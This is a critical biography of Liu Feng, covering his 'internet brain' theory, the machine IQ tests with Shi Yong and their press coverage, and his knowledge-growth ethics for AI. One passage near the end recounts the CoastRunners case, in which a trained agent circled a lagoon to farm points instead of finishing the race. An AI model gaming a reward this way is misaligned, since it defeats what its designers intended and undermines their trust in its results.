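# Liu Feng (刘锋): a professional biography of the Chinese writer on the internet brain and internet evolution

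## Early career and the idea of the internet brain, to 2012

Liu Feng (刘锋) is a computer scientist and author in Beijing who has argued since 2008 that the internet is evolving towards the structure of a human brain, although nobody designed it that way. Liu calls this idea the internet brain. With Shi Yong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Liu later devised an IQ test for machines and people, then turned to AI ethics, to data systems for running cities and, from 2024, to a general theory of agents. The IQ test and the city systems are both based on the internet brain idea.

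Several other scientists share the name. 刘峰, who has a staff page at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, researches cyberattack and defence at the Academy's Institute of Information Engineering. That name is pronounced the same but written with a different second character. Two others are written 刘锋, with the same characters as the writer. One is a mechanical engineer, the subject of Wuhan University's *刘锋* (2023), and the other is a physicist at Shanghai Normal University. All of them can appear as Feng Liu on English-language papers.

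Liu's papers from 2015 to 2018 contain nothing about schooling or any job before 2008. *Definition and Research of Internet Neurology* (Liu, 2015) gives Liu's title as "Dr." and lists an address at the School of Computer and Information Technology of Beijing Jiaotong University. *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) lists Liu's workplace as the Academy's Research Center on Fictitious Economy and Data Science. Both papers give the same e-mail address, so the two affiliations belong to one person.

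### The paper of September 2008

Liu dates the idea's first appearance to 23 September 2008, in a paper he wrote with two colleagues, Peng Geng and Liu Ying, and published on China Science Paper Online, a website for Chinese research papers. Liu and Shi (2018), in *Research on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, call the paper *Trends and Laws of Internet Evolution* in their text and *Discovery and Analysis of Internet Evolution Laws* in their reference list. Liu's other papers also vary between the two titles. The year and the lead authors match, so this is almost certainly one paper under two names. In *智慧社会的产生、建设与未来，基于互联网大脑模型的研究*, a Chinese article on the "smart society" from 2018 or later, Liu described the three as a research team from the Academy but did not say what post he held there.

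This account of the paper's argument relies on Liu's own later descriptions, which differ. According to his 2015 description, which is modest, the paper argued that the internet and the brain can each help explain the other. The brain's known structure can be used to predict the internet's next step, and the fast-changing internet gives hints about the brain. The paper stressed that this was prediction, not planning. In this version, it also argued that the brain ought to contain an address coding system and a search engine, and it included a brain-like diagram of the internet.

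Liu (2017), in *City Brain, a New Architecture of Smart City*, quotes much stronger claims from the same paper. In this version, the internet will come to closely resemble the human brain, with its own sight, hearing, touch, movement, memory, and central and autonomic nervous systems. Experiments "will prove" that the brain has a search engine like Google, a social network like Facebook, addresses like IPv4 (the internet's numbering scheme) and routing like Cisco's. The two quotations could come from different pages of one paper. But Liu, Shi and Li (2018), in *Analysis of the Relation between Artificial Intelligence and the Internet*, attribute much of the same wording to research "from 2005" and cite no publication from that year. On a cautious reading, Liu and the others proposed a two-way comparison in 2008 and drew a picture of it, and the confident list may partly reflect later retelling.

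Liu and colleagues recalled that the picture of the internet as a brain came from everyday observations. People were already controlling printers and copiers remotely, and doctors were operating on patients through a network, which looked like the beginnings of a motor nervous system. Chinese water authorities had put sensors in soil, rivers and air to help them plan for floods and droughts, which resembled bodily sensation. Google's Street View cameras resembled sight.

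In 2010 Liu followed with an article in the journal *Complex Systems and Complexity Science*. The article added virtual neurons and a virtual reflex arc, and proposed experiments to look for internet-like functions in the brain.

### Which technology plays which part

Liu and Shi define the internet brain as the giant brain-like system that forms as the internet evolves towards a close likeness to the human brain. It takes in people, AI programs, tools and factories, and also rivers, mountains, animals and plants once sensors report on them. In the Chinese article, Liu set out the order in which waves of technology laid down its parts:

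| Year | Wave of technology | Part of the internet brain |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Blogs, Web 2.0, social networks | Network of neurons |
| 2008 | Internet of things (objects and sensors with network connections) | Sensory nervous system |
| 2009 | Cloud computing | Central nervous system |
| 2010 | Mobile internet, optical fibre, 3G | Nerve fibres |
| 2012 | Industry 4.0 and the industrial internet (networked factories and machines) | Motor nervous system |
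| 2013 | Big data | Data from which intelligence develops |
| 2015 | Artificial intelligence | Activation and linking of all the nervous systems |

The dates are imprecise. A few paragraphs earlier in the same article, Liu dates the start of social networks to around 2000, the internet of things to 2009 and cloud computing to 2010. Most of the rows are also dated after the 2008 paper, so at least the later pairings must be additions. Liu and colleagues more or less acknowledge this by presenting their account of cloud computing, Industry 4.0, drones and the rest as a new analysis of the old diagram.

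Cloud computing has the central role because companies that once ran their own servers now share a few very large installations, which receive data from users and sensors and send services back. Drones, self-driving vehicles, 3D printers and factory robots are the muscles. The cloud directs them, and they return data about what they have done. Edge computing, which does some of the processing in the camera or car itself, provides the nerve endings.

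The neurons are the oddest part of the scheme and the part Liu cares about most. An ordinary social network connects people, but Liu expects every building, car, shopping mall and household appliance to have an account too, automatically post its own condition, and exchange messages with people and other things. Liu calls this larger network "Big SNS", from "social networking service". A street lamp with an account is as much a neuron in it as a resident with one. Sensors and servers supply the accounts with information and computing power, but Liu counts the connections between the accounts as the neural network.

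### The cloud reflex arc

Liu treats a loop of action as the other essential part. In an animal, a reflex arc has five components: a receptor that registers a stimulus, a nerve that carries the signal inward, a nerve centre, a nerve that carries the response outward, and an effector, such as a muscle, that acts. The knee jerk is the usual example. A cloud reflex arc has five corresponding components: a networked sensor, a communication line, cloud computers with their data and AI programs, a second line, and a connected device or a person.

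Liu's standard example is a fire in an office building. A temperature sensor detects heat above a set limit, and a gas sensor detects rising carbon dioxide. The alarm travels over the internet to a server, which commands the building's firefighting robot to turn its water gun on the fire. The arc would end in people instead of a robot if the server alerted the nearest fire brigade, or in software if it passed the alarm to an AI program that judges how dangerous the fire is and whether to report it. An arc can also begin with a sensor, a person or a program, and combining the three beginnings with the three endings gives the nine types that Liu lists. The Chinese article names several other arcs without working through them. One is a traffic arc, which would presumably run from a camera that detects a queue, to a cloud server that calculates a new timing, to the signal at the junction.

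The term "reflex" fits some of these cases only loosely. A knee jerk is fast, fixed and happens without deliberation, while a program that assesses the danger and determines whether to send an alert is closer to judgement, and an engineer would call the whole arrangement a control loop. In Liu's human-to-human type, a watchman presses a button and a server calls the fire brigade, which is roughly what a wired fire alarm did long before cloud computing. The typology is still useful as a checklist. A city planner can use it to identify hazards that have a sensor but nothing to act on its signal, and Liu later used the model in this way in writing on city brains.

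### Earlier global brains

Comparisons of this kind are older than the internet. Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, traces them back through the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who held that society is an organism but found no brain in it, because no global information network existed in his time. In 1938, H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia as a "planetary memory". Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist, expected human thought to form a single layer around the earth. The physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982, and in the 1990s the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress applied the idea to the internet.

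In 1996, the cyberneticist Heylighen came across Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician who was writing algorithms for a computer system that would be intelligent on a global scale. The two founded a Global Brain Group to discuss such projects. With Johan Bollen, then a doctoral student, Heylighen also worked out rules by which the web would strengthen the sequences of links that people often follow, much as a synapse grows stronger with use, and eventually reduce each sequence to a single link. Anyone can test such rules on a real website by checking whether readers find things faster.

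Liu's model, by contrast, is an anatomy that labels the parts of a network other people are building for their own reasons. Matching organs to institutions was not new either, since James Grier Miller had done it systematically in 1978 for both living and social systems. Judging by Heylighen's history, Liu's own contributions appear to be the detailed assignment of twenty-first-century technologies to organs, the reflex arc with its nine types, and the habit of reasoning backwards from the internet to the brain.

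Liu overstated his claim to priority. In his 2015 paper, he wrote that researchers in the United States and other countries began to notice the link between the internet and brain science "from 2012", citing a study of network growth by Dmitri Krioukov. But Heylighen and Bollen had published on the web as a "super-brain" in 1996.

Liu came closest to a working model when he and colleagues proposed building a miniature internet brain inside a supercomputer. They planned to connect it to a laboratory sensor network, run a small social network, encyclopaedia and search engine on it to generate data, and then apply machine learning to the results. They did not report trying it.

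### Does the analogy predict anything?

Heylighen's standard for the whole field is that anyone who wants to understand where technology is going has to get past metaphor and offer mechanisms. That is a fair standard to apply to Liu, and the forward half of his theory, from brain to internet, does poorly on it. The sensory and central nervous systems, which stand for the internet of things and cloud computing, were hardly forecasts, because both technologies had drawn attention before the 2008 paper. The International Telecommunication Union published a report on the internet of things in November 2005, and by Liu and colleagues' own account, cloud computing became a hot topic after IBM and Google announced a partnership in October 2007.

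The motor system supports Liu's theory better. A reader who took the diagram seriously in 2008 would have correctly expected far more machinery to come under network control, but so would a reader who had only noticed the remote-controlled printers. Liu's descriptions of the paper give no date or quantity for the change, and no observation that would count against the theory. The categories are also very broad. Any connected device that measures something is a sense organ, any that moves something is a muscle, and any cable is a nerve. Big data and AI match no particular organ and are included as raw material and activation.

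Liu also claims that the evolution has a direction. He names two wheels that drive the internet forward, scientific research and commercial competition. Those explain why it grows, but not why it should grow into a brain. Biology gives this claim less support than the word "evolution" suggests. Heylighen points out that standard Darwinian theory describes variation and selection as erratic and undirected, and that separate units rarely merge into a larger whole because free riders exploit the ones that cooperate. Liu could reply that any large system that has to sense, decide and act will end up with parts for each. That is probably true, but it applies equally to an army or a crab, so it gives no special reason to expect a human brain.

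The backward half, from internet to brain, is riskier and more interesting because neuroscientists could in principle find something like a search engine or an address system in the brain if it has one. In March 2010, Liu ran a classroom experiment on the search-engine idea at what is now the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Liu also conjectured that neurons exchange short messages as microbloggers do, with some equivalent of following and adding friends, but conceded that nobody had shown this. In 2015, Liu cited as support a new finding from the University of Basel that a neuron connects to many others but has strong links only with the few most similar to it. This pattern resembles a circle of friends, but the finding concerns the strength of connections and leaves open whether anything like a microblog runs over them.

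Liu seems to have known how much remained unsettled. The same 2015 paper ends with sixteen questions for a proposed discipline of "internet neurology", some of them quite speculative (one concerns the internet brain's dreams). The first is whether the internet is in fact evolving towards a brain-like state, as Liu had claimed in print seven years earlier, and whether that evolution follows any rule.

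### *Internet Evolution Theory* (2012)

Liu gathered this work into a book, *Internet Evolution Theory* (互联网进化论), which Tsinghua University Press published in September 2012. By his own summary, he describes each of the internet's nervous systems in the book and explains how the internet's reflex arc works. He also looks for internet-like phenomena in the human brain, reports the results of the 2010 classroom experiment and sets out the microblogging conjecture. That year, Liu and Shi Yong began to ask whether anyone could measure the intelligence of the evolving internet brain, which led to their IQ test.

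## Testing the intelligence of machines with Shi Yong, 2012–2017

Liu and Shi first set out to measure the internet itself. *The Search Engine IQ Test based on the Internet IQ Evaluation Algorithm* (Liu, 2014), a set of conference slides, defined an "Internet IQ" for the whole network and a separate IQ for each kind of application, such as e-mail, social networks and search engines. The testing may have begun with search engines because nobody can put a question to the whole internet. By 2015 Liu and Shi were proposing a scale for any intelligent system, human or machine.

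### Shi Yong, the Academy's centre and Liu's doctorate

Shi specialises in data mining and in decisions that must balance several criteria. In 2017 Shi directed the Academy's Research Center on Fictitious Economy and Data Science and was a professor at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. "Fictitious economy" is a standard term in Chinese Marxist writing for finance and credit, as opposed to manufacturing and labour, according to a blog post, Laboratorium's *Research Center on Fictitious Economy and Data Science* (2009). The IQ project fits the data science part of the centre's name. Shi was still its director in December 2021, and by then was also a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to China Daily's *Conference on fictitious economy, Cheng Siwei award ceremony held* (2021).

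The third author of the 2017 papers, Liu Ying, was an associate professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences who worked on e-commerce and internet data. A Liu Ying, quite possibly the same person, also co-wrote the 2008 paper on internet evolution.

Liu Feng's Beijing Jiaotong University address probably reflects part-time doctoral study. *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence* (Liu and Shi, April 2015) describes Liu as "Dr. M (on-job)", apparently a rendering of the Chinese term for someone taking a doctorate while employed. *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (Liu and Shi, December 2015) gives the same address. The byline of a 2017 paper by Liu and colleagues lists Liu at the Academy's centre, without naming a post, and at an Academy laboratory for big data mining. Its author note calls Liu a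 computing doctor of Beijing Jiaotong University, and its references include Liu's 2015 degree thesis there, on search engine IQ tests. The doctorate therefore almost certainly dates from 2015 and grew out of this project, though the evidence comes from Liu's own papers and not a university record.

Shi also held editorial roles at the publications where the work appeared. Liu and Shi (2014) reported the first results at a Moscow conference in June 2014, in *The Search Engine IQ Test based on the Internet IQ Evaluation Algorithm*, and Shi co-edited the proceedings. Later papers appeared in the *International Journal of Information Technology & Decision Making* and *Annals of Data Science*, and by 2017 Shi was editor-in-chief of both. These roles make publication weaker evidence of outside approval, but they do not show that the papers escaped review, since editors commonly pass their own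 submissions to a colleague.

### One model for people and machines

Liu and Shi wanted a numerical measure of machine intelligence, which existing tests did not provide. In the Turing test, a judge questions a hidden respondent and guesses whether it is human. The result depends heavily on the judge, and it cannot show how far a machine lags behind people or how fast it is catching up. In 2015 Liu and Shi connected the lack of a measure to the public argument over whether AI threatened humanity. Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced fears, and nobody had a measure that could support or allay those fears.

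Liu and Shi proposed the standard intelligence model, which describes any person, machine or network by four abilities: taking in knowledge, giving it out, storing it and creating it. Input, output and storage come from the von Neumann architecture, the 1945 plan that most computers still follow. Liu and Shi added a generator of new ideas and a shared external memory, and named the result the "Liufeng-Shiyong architecture". They drew on David Wechsler, the psychologist who developed a widely used IQ test, for the idea that intelligence has several distinct components.

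The score is a weighted sum of the four abilities:

Q = a·f(I) + b·f(O) + c·f(S) + d·f(C), where a + b + c + d = 100%

I stands for input, O for output, S for storage and C for creation, and each f is a mark out of 100. Twenty psychologists set the weights using the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. They gave input and output 10% each, storage 15% and creation 65%.

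In their December 2015 paper, Liu and Shi defined creation strictly, as producing true knowledge that is new both to the system and to the common stock of all intelligent systems. Their test questions require much less. One asks for the odd one out among a snake, a tree, a tiger, a dog and a rabbit. Another describes a person who lets go of a pen and sees it float away, and asks where that person probably is. A child who answers "in space" has reasoned well but has added nothing to the common stock of knowledge.

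### The test of 2014

Liu and Shi divided the four abilities into 15 sub-tests. The six for input and output had one question each, a version of "1 + 1 = ?" in text, speech or a drawing. The other nine had four questions each, on general knowledge, translation, arithmetic, ranking, selection, association, storytelling, guessing and finding a rule. A search engine scored zero on a question if the tester could not enter it, if the first result lacked the right answer, or if the reply took more than three minutes.

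The Moscow version covered seven engines. China's so.com led with 25 points and Google had 21. Liu attributed Google's lower score mainly to its lack of a special tool for submitting pictures. When Liu and Shi extended the test to 50 engines, Google got full marks for picture input and came first with 26.5. The picture question, which tested whether a user could submit a drawing of a sum, is worth 4 points, so it accounted for most of Google's 5.5-point rise.

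Liu and Shi published the marks for each sub-test, so a reader can rebuild the scores by hand. Google earned all 10 points for input. It answered three of the four general-knowledge questions, for 4.5 of 6 points, and every translation and arithmetic question, for 3 and 6 more. It got nothing for creation and 3 points for answering in text. The sum is 10 + 4.5 + 3 + 6 + 0 + 3 = 26.5. The same arithmetic gives these totals for the people:

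| Ability (maximum points) | Google | Six-year-old | Eighteen-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in (10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Storing (15) | 13.5 | 3 | 12 |
| Creating (65) | 0 | 32.5 | 65 |
| Giving out (10) | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 26.5 | 55.5 | 97 |

Google beat the eighteen-year-old on stored knowledge. All 50 engines scored zero on all six creation sub-tests, which carried 65% of the weight. Those sub-tests therefore did not distinguish one engine from another, and they limited every engine to 35 points at most, well below the six-year-old's 55.5, whatever it scored on the other three abilities. If the four abilities had been weighted equally, Google would still have lost to the six-year-old, 55 to 67.5, but it would have had about four-fifths of the child's score instead of just under half.

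Liu and Shi concluded from the zeros that machines were advancing quickly in recognising, storing and returning knowledge but very slowly in creating it, and suggested that people and machines might divide the work that way. But search engines in 2014 were built to find pages, so asking one to tell a story about a panda, a rainbow and a hunter tested a function its makers had not tried to build. Nineteen of the 50 engines, including sites from Norway, Greece and Solomon Islands, scored exactly 6 points, the score for handling "1 + 1" in text and nothing else. The testers used a Chinese-language browser, and some of these engines may have handled the language of the questions badly.

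### How many people took the test?

In April 2015 Liu and Shi reported testing 150 people, 50 at each of the ages 6, 12 and 18. They mention twenty children in the caption on their table of human results. In December they referred to "three human subjects" and gave the same scores.

The marks suggest that the smallest number is correct. Every human mark in every sub-test is a multiple of 25, as it must be when one person answers four questions worth 25 points each. Averages over 50 children would almost never all be multiples of 25. The published human scores therefore look like the results of three individuals, or of groups whose answers the authors combined in a way they did not describe. Either way, the score for "a six-year-old" cannot represent six-year-olds in general.

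The name "absolute IQ" adds to the confusion, because Liu and Shi's scale is a mark out of 100. An ordinary IQ compares people with others of their own age and sets the average at 100, so an average six-year-old scores 100, not 55.5. The eighteen-year-old's 97 resembles a normal adult IQ only by coincidence. Liu and Shi also calculated a relative score centred on 100, which put the child at 102.39 and Google at 102.13. Google's figure seems to be an error, since the child's score and most of the other entries imply about 100.7.

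Liu and Shi acknowledged that the scale could be much improved, and proposed more sub-tests, a larger question bank and yearly testing. By December they had described a bank of 600 questions, from which a tester would draw 60. The published scores did not change, so they evidently still came from the original, shorter test.

### The retest of 2016

The second round began in February 2016, and Liu and colleagues described it as still in progress when they published the results in 2017. They tested machines only and reprinted the human scores from 2014.

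| System or person | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Eighteen-year-old | 97 | Not retested |
| Twelve-year-old | 84.5 | Not retested |
| Six-year-old | 55.5 | Not retested |
| Google | 26.5 | 47.28 |
| Duer (Baidu's assistant) | – | 37.2 |
| Baidu | 23.5 | 32.92 |
| Sogou | 22 | 32.25 |
| Bing | 13.5 | 31.98 |
| Xiaobing (Microsoft's chatbot) | – | 24.48 |
| Siri | – | 23.94 |

The apparent progress is large, but the 2014 and 2016 scores may not be on the same scale. Under the 2014 weights and marking, every total is a multiple of 0.25, so no set of answers could produce 47.28. Six of the seven machine scores for 2016 have the same problem. The team must have changed the questions, the marking or the weights, or averaged several runs, but the paper contains only the totals. The team also didn't specify which Google product it tested in 2016. If it was a voice assistant and not the search engine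 tested in 2014, some of the gain comes from testing a different product.

These scores describe products from 2014 and 2016 and are now of historical interest. Any current chatbot can write the story about the panda.

### Seven grades, and AlphaGo in the third

In December 2015 Liu and Shi had sorted intelligent systems into a few types. They put the whole internet in the same one as upgradable computers and simple animals, a type that gathers knowledge but creates none, and humans in the next type up. That was the nearest they came to answering their original question about the internet brain. In 2017 the team replaced these types with seven intelligence grades:

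| Grade | Condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Input without output, or the reverse | None in practice |
| 1 | No exchange of information with a human tester | Stones, sticks, drops of water |
| 2 | Input and output, with fixed knowledge | Smart refrigerators and washing machines |
| 3 | Knowledge that can grow through upgrades | Home computers, mobile phones |
| 4 | Knowledge also shared with other systems over a network | Google Brain, Baidu Brain, RoboEarth robots |
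| 5 | Creation of new knowledge as well | Humans |
| 6 | All four abilities approach infinity | An all-knowing God |

The boundary between grades 3 and 4 was already out of date in 2017. Liu and colleagues limited grade 3 to devices upgraded by USB stick, CD or similar means and gave phones as an example, but phones by then routinely updated themselves over the internet. The grades also fit poorly with the scores. Any system in grades 2 to 4 has a creation score of zero, which limits it to 35 points under the 2014 weights. Google's score of 47.28 would therefore place it in grade 5 alongside humans, but Liu and colleagues did not draw that conclusion.

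Their test case was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. They argued that it met the conditions for grade 2 because it could play an opponent and store data, and for grade 3 because its makers had repeatedly improved it through training. They withheld grade 4 because Google did not yet let outsiders challenge it online, a reason that has more to do with Google's release policy than with the program's abilities.

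Liu and colleagues withheld grade 5 from AlphaGo because they judged that it followed rules set by people. It produced games nobody had played before, but they did not think novelty was enough. A program that multiplies two random numbers 361 times, once for each point on a Go board, also produces a list nobody has seen, but that does not make it creative. The comparison shows that novelty alone is not creativity, but it leaves out the quality of AlphaGo's new moves, which were good enough to beat a champion.

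Feldman (2017) raised a similar objection in *Study Ranks Google as Most Intelligent AI*. Human players also learn from other humans and choose moves in response to their opponents, and AlphaGo's trainers could not predict its strategies. Feldman concluded that Liu and colleagues had in effect reserved creativity for humans. Liu and colleagues had said they would reconsider if a program gathered its own Go data, reprogrammed itself and learned from simulated games without human help. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without using human games. This met much of the condition, though people had still written the learning procedure.

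### The press in October 2017

English-language news sites picked up the study in the first days of October 2017. Chong reported in *Google's AI is no smarter than a 6-year-old, study says*, for the technology site CNET, that Google had declined to comment. Lin Hsuan-Tien, chief data scientist at the Taiwanese start-up Appier, agreed that AI had not reached a six-year-old's intelligence, but added that systems built for one task could outperform most people at it.

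News reports got many of the details wrong. HotHardware's *Google AI Boasts Much Higher IQ Than Microsoft Bing And Apple Siri* credited the research to Cornell University, presumably because Cornell ran the server that hosted the preprint, and BGR's *Researchers Find That Google's AI Has A Higher IQ Than Siri* repeated the mistake. Wang's *Who has the smartest artificial intelligence system?*, for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, said that Baidu had not taken part in 2014, when in fact it had tied for second among the search engines. Li (2017), in *Google AI Assistant Smartest in Human IQ Tests*, treated all the systems as voice assistants and compared their scores with the normal adult range of 85 to 115, which belongs to a different scale. Feldman, by contrast, assumed that "Google" meant the search engine.

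Several reporters found the scores reassuring. Futurism's *Google’s AI Still Isn’t Smarter Than a First Grader* cited them as evidence against Elon Musk's warnings, while noting that this was one measure among many. Liu and colleagues had sketched one curve on which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and another on which it approaches the human level without passing it, and said that regular testing would show which was right. Google's score had risen almost 21 points in two years and was about 8 points below the child's, which offers little reassurance if the two rounds are comparable at all.

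### Three IQs instead of one

*Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) revised the test in December 2017. It renamed the original measure "general IQ" and added sub-tests for reading emotions, telling friends from enemies, disguising one's intentions and moving to a given place. It also moved ranking and odd-one-out questions from creation to stored knowledge. Those questions had carried 17 of the 65 points for creation, so the change partly met the objection that the test had called ordinary reasoning creative. The new scale has a column for weights, but it is blank.

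They also conceded that a general test suits most products badly, because companies build them to serve people and not to compete with them. A separate "service IQ" would rate how well a product does its job, including whether it protects its user and gets help when it breaks down. Obedience to law and ethics would count towards this score and not towards the machine's general intelligence. "Value IQ" would divide the service IQ by the product's price and multiply by 100, a formula that fails for anything free, such as the search engines the project began with. They gave no product a score on either measure.

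## Superintelligence, AI ethics and city brains, 2018–2023

A few months after the press reported Google's score, Liu joined a public round table on AI and told the audience that fear of machine intelligence was misplaced. The transcript appeared in May 2018.

One listener asked whether the internet might already be self-aware, if each terminal counts as a neuron and each cable or wireless link as a nerve connection. Liu replied that the internet brain has two centres of intelligence. One is AI combined with the internet, which scored at about the level of a five- or six-year-old in tests. The other is the social network, which combines the thinking of its users. Liu said the second centre would score too high for the test's scale to measure, and concluded that collective human intelligence was far stronger than the machine intelligence people worried about.

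Liu imagined that score rather than measuring it. Even if someone in a crowd knows the right answer, the crowd still has to pick it out from the wrong ones, and Liu and Shi's own test gave search engines credit only for the first result. The comparison is also lopsided because it sets billions of people working together against a single product.

On self-awareness, Liu said that connecting nodes and lines does not produce consciousness. European scientists had linked large numbers of simulated neurons, and no consciousness had appeared. Basic questions about how the brain produces consciousness remained open, so Liu saw no scientific path to a conscious robot. The moderator, a biologist, was less certain, saying that consciousness has a material basis and that brains differ from computers mainly in complexity, so a complex enough computer might one day be conscious. The failed simulations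 cannot settle the matter, since they show only that those particular networks did not become conscious.

Another listener asked whether two robots that learned to understand each other could keep growing more intelligent until they became conscious. Liu answered that computers had been exchanging information since the first communication protocols. Even if two machines discovered something new together, he said, programmers and scientists would be behind it, because a machine can perform a function only if someone has designed the program for it. He added that any conflict over AI would be between groups of people.

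Chen Xiaoliang, an AI entrepreneur on the panel, pointed out that a system can do great harm without being conscious, a risk that Liu's argument about consciousness does not cover. Chen said that AI was already used in finance and tended to concentrate control. If one system came to run the financial markets, self-driving cars and household devices, the damage might have nothing to do with whether it was conscious.

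Liu was also fairly relaxed about jobs. Several hundred ticket sellers at the Palace Museum had recently lost their jobs to online booking, and Liu blamed the combination of AI and the internet more than AI itself. He thought scientists, artists and musicians would be relatively safe because their work is creative, and that new occupations would appear, as livestreaming had.

### A superintelligence that includes people

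Liu's concept of superintelligence includes people, whereas most English-language writing on AI risk uses the term for a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything. In the essay on the smart society, Liu predicted that after 2020 human collective intelligence and the internet's AI would merge and complement each other, like the two hemispheres of one brain.

A fuller statement survives in 21CTO's *Can the Internet Brain Spark a New Superintelligence?*, a summary of an essay on the prospects for 2019. 21CTO, a site for software developers, does not name the essay's author. But the essay matches technologies to organs almost exactly as Liu does, so Liu very probably wrote it. It defines superintelligence by a sum:

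ΩSI = HI + MI + CI

HI stands for human intelligence, MI for machine intelligence and CI for cloud intelligence. Together they include billions of people and tens of billions of sensors and devices. People form the right hemisphere, and machines and the cloud form the left. The system is supposed to become more intelligent, link more things and cover more space until it spans the cosmos. The summary credits the name "Ω" to a philosopher called "De Rijk", almost certainly a garbled form of 德日进 (De Rijin), the Chinese name of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who called the endpoint of evolution the Omega point. Teilhard died in 1955, so the essay's author must have borrowed the letter from him.

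Liu's book 崛起的超级智能 (roughly "The Rising Superintelligence") reportedly came out in 2019. Given the date, "superintelligence" very likely has the same meaning there, the network of people and machines rather than a machine on its own.

This definition makes superintelligence sound safer than it may be, because it includes all of humanity in the system instead of treating the system as a rival. The sum can keep rising while the human share of it shrinks, and the formula doesn't specify who would then make the decisions.

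### An ethics built on knowledge

In their 2018 paper on AI ethics, Liu and Shi tried to provide a standard for such decisions. They argued that people have never agreed on one moral code partly because they do not know where human society is heading, and that if researchers could establish this direction, they could derive the ethics from it.

Liu and Shi's evidence for a direction was the growth of brains from fish to humans, the development of the internet brain and their own seven intelligence grades. They wrote that knowledge and the ability to use it keep increasing in all three. The grades are weak evidence because Liu and Shi arranged them in ascending order themselves.

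They called the thing that grows the population knowledge base, or PKB, and wrote it as a function of time:

PKB(t) = Gene(t) + Sci(t) + Tech(t)

Gene is all the genetic information a population holds, Sci is the natural phenomena and laws it has discovered, and Tech is its technical ability to change nature. Liu and Shi gave no units for these terms, so they can't be added together, and the formula is more useful as a list of what counts than as a measurement.

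They expected the knowledge base to approach omniscience and omnipotence as time approaches infinity. This state matches the all-knowing being at the top of their intelligence grades. They identified it with Teilhard's Omega point, though Teilhard had meant something more religious, a convergence of minds in God.

Liu and Shi also held that species compete through their knowledge bases. In their view, humans won because theirs had been expanding for 100,000 years, while those of other organisms had not changed for thousands of years. The claim about other organisms is doubtful for the genetic part of their knowledge bases, since bacteria can add to their genetic information by evolving resistance to a new antibiotic within a few years.

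The ethical rule, which is based on the supposed direction, is that behaviour is good if it promotes or protects the growth of the knowledge base and bad if it hinders or harms it. But even if knowledge has always grown, it does not follow that people ought to make it grow. Someone might favour more knowledge because it cures diseases, but then health is the real standard and knowledge is only a means to it.

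The paper applies the rule to the trolley problem, in which a runaway train is heading for a fork with five captives on one track and one on the other. Liu and Shi would first ask which side will contribute more to humanity's future knowledge. If nobody can tell, and there is no third option, the switchman should reluctantly save the five. If he knew, however, that the one captive was close to developing a vaccine and that the five would never discover anything, the rule would favour saving the one.

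Liu and Shi also accepted this kind of ranking in an example from the disaster film *2012*, in which the US president sends a physicist to safety and stays behind, saying that one scientist is worth dozens of officials. They argued that a scientist matters more than a president to the continuation of knowledge and to new discoveries.

The rule could permit sacrificing people judged less useful, such as the very old, the severely disabled or those with no schooling. An AI system that followed it would have to estimate each person's future contribution, which nobody knows how to do.

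Liu and Shi replied that these choices arise only in extreme emergencies. In the vast majority of cases, they argued, society should protect individual interests and not let group interests override them, because people who are free to explore are an important source of new knowledge. This reasoning protects people fairly broadly in ordinary life, since nobody knows who will make the next discovery. But it still protects them for their possible usefulness, and the protection lapses in an emergency, when they need it most. The genetic term doesn't fully solve this problem, because although everyone carries some genetic information, it would count the second of two identical twins for almost nothing.

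At the end of the paper, Liu and Shi acknowledged that future research must find out how to avoid the mistakes of social Darwinism, which applied the survival of the fittest to human society and excused neglect of the weak. They also asked how to keep their standard from holding back the development it was meant to serve. They answered neither question, so they did not rule out a social Darwinist use of their proposed basis for AI ethics.

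### Creativity and programmers' control

A third example in the ethics paper came from 2017, when viewers protested at a video in which someone at Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company, pushed over a robot carrying boxes. Liu and Shi denied that the robot had human rights. They wrote that AI shares some human mental functions but cannot replace people in creativity or in judging what a creation is worth. They argued that it remains a tool because it also cannot choose the direction of its own evolution.

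The claim about creativity did not hold up for long. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues (2023) described FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote short programs, a separate program scored them, and the model built on the best ones. FunSearch found a larger cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known. The result was new to everyone, so it met Liu and Shi's strict definition of creation. It also came in science, one of the fields Liu had told the 2018 audience would be relatively safe. The other half of the claim, about judging what a creation is worth, holds up better in this case, because people chose the problem and wrote the program that scored the answers.

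Liu's claim that programmers keep control is only partly right. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly without finishing the race. People had built and trained the program, as Liu said, and they could switch it off. But they had wanted it to race, and nobody had designed it to go in circles. Liu's reasoning that a machine can do only what a programmer has designed it to do fits hand-written programs reasonably well, but training can produce behaviour that no programmer specified. Chen's objection also applies, since none of this depended on whether the program was conscious.

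### The smart society and Hangzhou's City Brain

Liu was also applying the internet brain to government. In October 2017 the Chinese Communist Party's 19th Congress called for a "smart society". Liu responded with an essay, probably written in early 2018, since the latest event it mentions is a Shanghai city plan of 30 January that year. In it, he defines a smart society as one organised through the internet brain. He suggests judging how smart a society is by how many kinds of cloud reflex arc (loops from sensor to cloud to response) it has and how fast they run, though this measure doesn't account for whether a city is responding to the right things.

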